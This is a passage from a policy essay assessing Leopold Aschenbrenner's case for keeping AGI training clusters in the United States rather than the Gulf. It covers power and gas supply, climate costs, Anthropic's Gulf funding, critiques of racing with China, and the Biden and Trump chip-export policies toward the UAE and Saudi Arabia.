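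The Supreme Court ruled in May 2025 that judges must give agencies wide discretion over the scope of environmental reviews under NEPA. Two months later, President Trump ordered agencies to look for exemptions that large data-center projects could use. The Energy Department is leasing land for the Portsmouth project, according to the department's fact sheet, *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio*. The administration is hurrying the project's environmental review, according to Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), which relies on reporting by Heatmap News.

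Aschenbrenner would find less to like in other parts of power policy. The administration has withdrawn regulatory support for transmission projects, according to *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), an Environmental Defense Fund analysis. State regulators still decide on power plants in Ohio, including at Portsmouth. Aschenbrenner also wanted deregulation to speed up solar, batteries, geothermal and small reactors, especially if the country wouldn't accept gas. Congress instead ended the tax credits for wind and solar early, and the administration blocked permits for clean power on federal land and banned imports of solar inverters, which convert a panel's output for the grid. Courts have reversed some of the administration's actions against clean power. The government doesn't seem to take his warning about power seriously, since it has made clean power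 harder to build while buyers of equipment for gas plants wait until 2031.

### Climate, and the case for solar

Burning 14 to 24 bcf/d of gas would release roughly 290 to 480 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 6 to 10% of current American emissions from energy. A 10 GW cluster would emit a tenth as much. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the warming. Oil & Gas Watch estimates that the first 1.7 GW at Portsmouth could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, as much as 1.9 million cars and trucks. Aschenbrenner says he would prefer clean energy, but that national security matters more.

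One reply to the climate objection is that a cluster in the Gulf would burn fossil fuel too. Most electricity in the region comes from gas, and Kuwait and Saudi Arabia also burn oil for power. The UAE has four nuclear reactors and a lot of solar, and the planned Abu Dhabi campus is supposed to use both along with gas. But existing customers already buy the reactors' output, so if a cluster takes it, they will need more power from gas plants. Moving a cluster from Kuwait to Pennsylvania would therefore do little harm to the climate and might help slightly.

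The reply holds only if the cluster would otherwise be built in the Gulf. A cluster in Norway would meet Aschenbrenner's security test and run almost entirely on hydropower, though a 10 GW cluster would need more than half of the electricity Norway generates. If cheap gas leads companies to build clusters they wouldn't otherwise have built anywhere, all of those clusters' emissions are extra.

Aschenbrenner's second choice is solar with batteries. In a footnote, he says this isn't "totally crazy" but is rougher than gas, and he gives no calculation. Costs have since moved in solar's favor, though the cheapest new solar farms with storage still produce power at $61 per megawatt-hour, against $51 for the cheapest combined-cycle gas plants, according to Lazard figures in TaiyangNews' *Lazard: Renewables Remain Cheapest New-Build US Power*. For a 1 GW cluster running all year, the difference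 is under $90 million, less than 1% of the revenue SemiAnalysis estimates. Solar also needs no turbines. For 2026, American developers planned 43.4 GW of solar and 24 GW of batteries but only 6.3 GW of gas, according to Energy Central's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*.

The difficulty with solar is running a cluster at night. Solar panels average about a quarter of their rated power over a year, so a 10 GW cluster would need about 40 GW of panels, nearly all the solar capacity planned for the country in 2026. A 14-hour winter night would require 140 GWh of storage. The 24 GW of batteries planned for that year would hold less than 100 GWh at the typical four-hour duration, and Lazard's price doesn't cover storage for a whole night. Aschenbrenner was probably right to rank gas first for a single site of that size. A company could run its cluster on solar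 by day and gas by night, which would save fuel and cut emissions, but it would need nearly as many turbines as with gas alone.

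## Who adopted the argument, who disputed it, and what did the United States do?

Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic has come closest to Aschenbrenner's position. In a message to staff that *WIRED* obtained in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use control of the AI supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument on page 87.

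However, Amodei's message to staff was mainly about Anthropic's plan to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, which he said would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. The company had previously opposed taking such money (Kurko, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, 2025). That September, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund became a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). MGX, an AI fund backed by the Abu Dhabi government, also invested and gained $20 billion when Anthropic went public in 2026 (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Aschenbrenner's fund invested alongside MGX in one round, according to an announcement from GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

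Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, contrasts Anthropic's warnings about repressive governments with Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. Anthropic has a partial defense, because a minority shareholder can't copy weights from a data center or surround it with soldiers. Taking Gulf money therefore avoids the dangers of theft and seizure, but it still gives the investor leverage, because a company that may need more money from a ruler will hesitate to offend him.

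Amodei's later writing is more moderate than Aschenbrenner's. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he ranks undemocratic countries with large data centers as a lesser danger than China. They could seize the data centers and use the AI inside, he writes, but most have no company able to develop frontier models. He accepts that data centers in these countries might help democracies compete with China, and he sees little risk in them unless they are very large, in which case he advises caution. He doesn't say how large that is. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay, he proposes that a coalition of democracies share chips among its members and gradually admit less democratic countries that meet its standards. A Gulf monarchy could in principle qualify, but the standards include giving up AI-powered repression.

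Anthropic also agrees with Aschenbrenner about electricity. Its *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the American AI industry will need at least 50 GW by 2028, and its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* warns that a power shortage could force developers overseas and expose their technology to adversaries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects that staying at the frontier will require 5 GW clusters within five years. It adds that American intelligence agencies have the legal power to respond to cyberattacks on data centers in the United States.

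These similarities are weak evidence that the essay changed anyone's mind about where to build. The United States had required licenses for advanced chip exports to much of the Middle East since October 2023, eight months before Aschenbrenner published. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, says the essay influenced many people's thinking about AI timelines and risks, including his own, but that is much broader than influence on where to build.

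### Does the argument encourage a race?

Critics in AI safety circles mostly objected to the essay's nationalism, of which the passage on clusters is one example. Some drew on securitization theory, from international relations, which holds that a problem becomes a security issue when someone with authority describes it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. People then accept measures they would normally reject, such as the months-long lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

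The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change, in a 2023 dissertation. He found that great powers tended to fail to deal with a threat when they saw it as a matter of national survival rather than humanity's survival. The critics think Aschenbrenner is encouraging the same failure with AI. If he persuades Washington that AGI will decide who dominates the world, Beijing may believe it too. Both governments would then hurry, and neither would trust the other enough for a pause or a joint project. A rival might even attack first if it believed American superintelligence would soon make its own nuclear weapons useless.

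This is a serious objection to racing, but a much less persuasive one to building at home. Governments that wanted to pause AI would need to find the large clusters and shut them down. That is easier if the clusters are in a few countries, and a 5 GW site in Abu Dhabi would add another government that had to agree. Sears's cases also include nuclear nonproliferation, which was at least partly successful. The superpowers supported it largely out of national interest, since each wanted fewer countries to have the bomb. Aschenbrenner's proposal to keep clusters out of third countries is more like that policy than like an arms race. His language is harder to defend, because calling the rulers of nondemocratic countries capricious dictators won't help persuade them to join the superintelligence agreement he wants.

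Another complaint is that the essay mostly treats other countries as thieves and ignores Europe, where companies run many clusters and the EU had just adopted a broad AI law. Aschenbrenner makes an exception for close allies, but he never compares an American site with a Finnish or Canadian one.

That comparison would have strengthened his case. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive places to build data centers, largely because major projects move fastest there. It estimates that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a data center a year sooner. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. An American company that can't get power at home could therefore go to Finland or Canada, both NATO democracies, rather than Abu Dhabi.

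The critics were right that Aschenbrenner underestimated Chinese researchers. Harris concludes that he did not foresee how much China would innovate independently or how well open-source models would do. If Chinese labs are only months behind, they have less to gain from stealing weights in the Gulf. But Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months might be decisive.

*The AI guys meet national security*, a blog post from June 2024, objects that Aschenbrenner uses the Middle East to dismiss every other concern. In its reading, he argues that permits, climate commitments and ordinary politics must all give way, or petrostates will get the data centers. The post claims that he offers nothing on renewables, which is unfair because he discusses solar as a fallback. But it was right to doubt that American politics would give way. By September 2026 Silicon Valley was looking into moving some of its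 computing abroad, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), and Saudi Arabia and the UAE were hoping to attract it.

### What if AGI comes later?

The essay's urgency comes from its forecast of AGI by 2027, which Kannegieter (2024) disputes in *AI Timelines and National Security*. He argues that Aschenbrenner assumes, without good evidence, that models can reason and that developers won't run out of good training data and will stop models from making things up. He cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating work like their own by 2060. He also warns that leaders who think they have three years to win a race for survival can justify almost anything.

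Some of Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date. His examples included ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power. Harris wrote in March 2026 that AGI by 2027 had looked implausible six months earlier but had become more credible again.

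If AGI arrived in 2035, the chips that Abu Dhabi received in 2027 would be obsolete, so it would gain little by seizing them. American companies would have had time to get the turbines and power lines they lack today, so they would have less reason to build abroad. Governments could also have tested inspections on ordinary commercial sites before anyone ran AGI there. These are good reasons to prefer licenses that Washington can tighten later over an immediate ban.

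Although a delay in AGI would reduce the danger of someone seizing today's chips, it would strengthen Aschenbrenner's argument by increasing the danger of dependence on the host. By 2035 American companies might rely heavily on the Abu Dhabi site and its power plants and grid connections, and the host would have had years to exploit that. AGI that arrives late may also need the trillion-dollar cluster, and American companies are nowhere near ordering enough turbines to power it.

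### The case for building in the Gulf

The main alternative is to let American companies build in the Gulf under American conditions. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argue for this in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, published by SemiAnalysis. They say the region has cheap energy, while American grids have reached their limits. It also has money to help finance data centers, which had become too expensive for even the largest technology companies to fund alone. Gulf funds can borrow cheaply and will pay for speculative projects that American finance chiefs reject. Much of this money would go to the United States. The Saudi company DataVolt promised $20 billion for American data centers, and the Emirati company G42 already had sites in Texas and New York.

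Patel and colleagues give a third reason for supporting the agreements, which they think will tie the Gulf to American hardware before Huawei can compete there. Other supporters say that if the United States refuses, China will take its place. But the SemiAnalysis article also reports that Huawei couldn't make enough AI chips to sell outside China. In 2025 the Gulf states therefore had no other large supplier of advanced chips, so Washington could have demanded stricter terms. It will lose some of this bargaining power if Huawei expands.

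The Gulf governments have also kept their ties to China. G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments, but it transferred them to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs G42 and oversees Lunate. The state telecom company e& still works with Huawei. Saudi state funds have invested in Chinese AI, and Huawei has opened a cloud business in the kingdom. Both governments seem to be hedging, which is sensible for them, but it means American chips may not secure their lasting loyalty.

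The argument about money is better, but it supports accepting Gulf investment in American clusters as much as building in the Gulf. Electricity is the strongest reason to build there. A company that can't get a gigawatt at home until 2030 will lose years of revenue by waiting, and a site in Abu Dhabi may be ready much sooner. Aschenbrenner would reply that choosing sites by how soon they can get power leads companies to build in the wrong country.

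Most supporters of the partnership don't want to trust the hosts either. Proposals include checks on suppliers and customers, regular outside audits, and a special inspector general who could demand documents from foreign partners. These measures would make secret misuse harder but could not stop a government from openly taking over the site.

### From Biden's limits to Trump's agreements

President Biden moved toward Aschenbrenner's policy in his last week in office. On January 14, 2025, he ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land for large AI data centers, so that companies would keep building frontier AI in the United States. Developers had to supply new clean power, and ordinary gas plants would not have qualified.

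A day earlier, the Commerce Department had announced a new chip-export rule, the Framework for AI Diffusion. Companies could ship chips freely to 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Norway, but the rule capped sales to most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A large American cloud company could get general permission to build abroad if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any single country outside the allied group.

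The 7% limit would have greatly reduced the danger of seizure. If a host took 7% of a company's computing power, the company would keep about 13 times as much as the host took. On the essay's trend, that lead equals a little over two years of growth, compared with one year if the host took a quarter. The rule also named the allies that Washington considered close enough, which the essay had not done.

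Companies never had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, starting a Gulf tour during which the Saudis and the Emiratis both reached agreements on AI. In July he also revoked Biden's order on data centers, though his own order, like Biden's, offered federal land for them.

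Under the Saudi agreement, a new state-backed company called Humain planned to install 500 megawatts of AMD chips and 500 megawatts of Nvidia chips over five years. Under the larger UAE agreement, G42 and American partners would build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI signed up for the first 1-gigawatt phase. According to Patel and colleagues, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The UAE also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as powerful as those it built at home.

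The finished campus would have half the power of the cluster that Aschenbrenner projects for 2028, but the first chip licenses were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, as Phenomenal World (2026) reports, and G42 received permission for the same number. The table assumes that each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling:

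| | Nvidia chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| G42's license, November 2025 | up to 35,000 | about 0.07 GW |
| First phase of the Abu Dhabi campus | about 500,000 | 1 GW |
| Full campus | about 2.5 million | 5 GW |
| Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2028 | about 5 million | 10 GW |

Filling the campus would take about five years at 500,000 chips a year, and G42's license covered only about a third of its yearly share. Washington could therefore still keep the campus well short of an AGI cluster by refusing later licenses.

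The Commerce Department made the November licenses conditional on security and reporting requirements. The May agreement had left many details, including rules for checking customers, to a joint working group. Patel and colleagues recommended surprise inspections, background checks on staff, and limits on how fast data could leave the site. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought it would be easy to keep the chips from reaching China, because someone could visit a data center and count the server racks.

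An inspector who counts racks will notice missing chips but not copied model weights. The debate in Congress was also mostly about smuggling. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said it was unclear how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, raised a similar concern. Senator Tom Cotton proposed requiring chips to report their location, though Patel and colleagues warn that anyone with physical access can fake such reports. These politicians shared Aschenbrenner's distrust of the deals, but he worries more about what a host country could do with a cluster that stays in place.

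The partnership continued despite the war with Iran. In September, Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that state-backed companies had kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect their workers. By then, Humain had raised its goal to more than 6 GW and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that an 18-month delay caused by the war would drop the UAE to fourth among possible hosts. American policy still favored building in the Gulf. Secretary of State Marco Rubio toured the region in July, and Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) interpreted the visit as a sign that Washington now saw the Gulf states as partners in AI infrastructure.

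Harris lists the Middle East among the specific predictions that Aschenbrenner mostly got right. Harris had Anthropic's model Claude grade the predictions and Google's Gemini check for mistakes, so this is a quick assessment. Its verdict on the forecast is reasonable, since Gulf governments offered power and money for clusters and American companies accepted. But it can't show whether accepting was dangerous, because the campus is unfinished and the chips licensed to G42 in 2025 would make a cluster only about as large as the largest in 2024.
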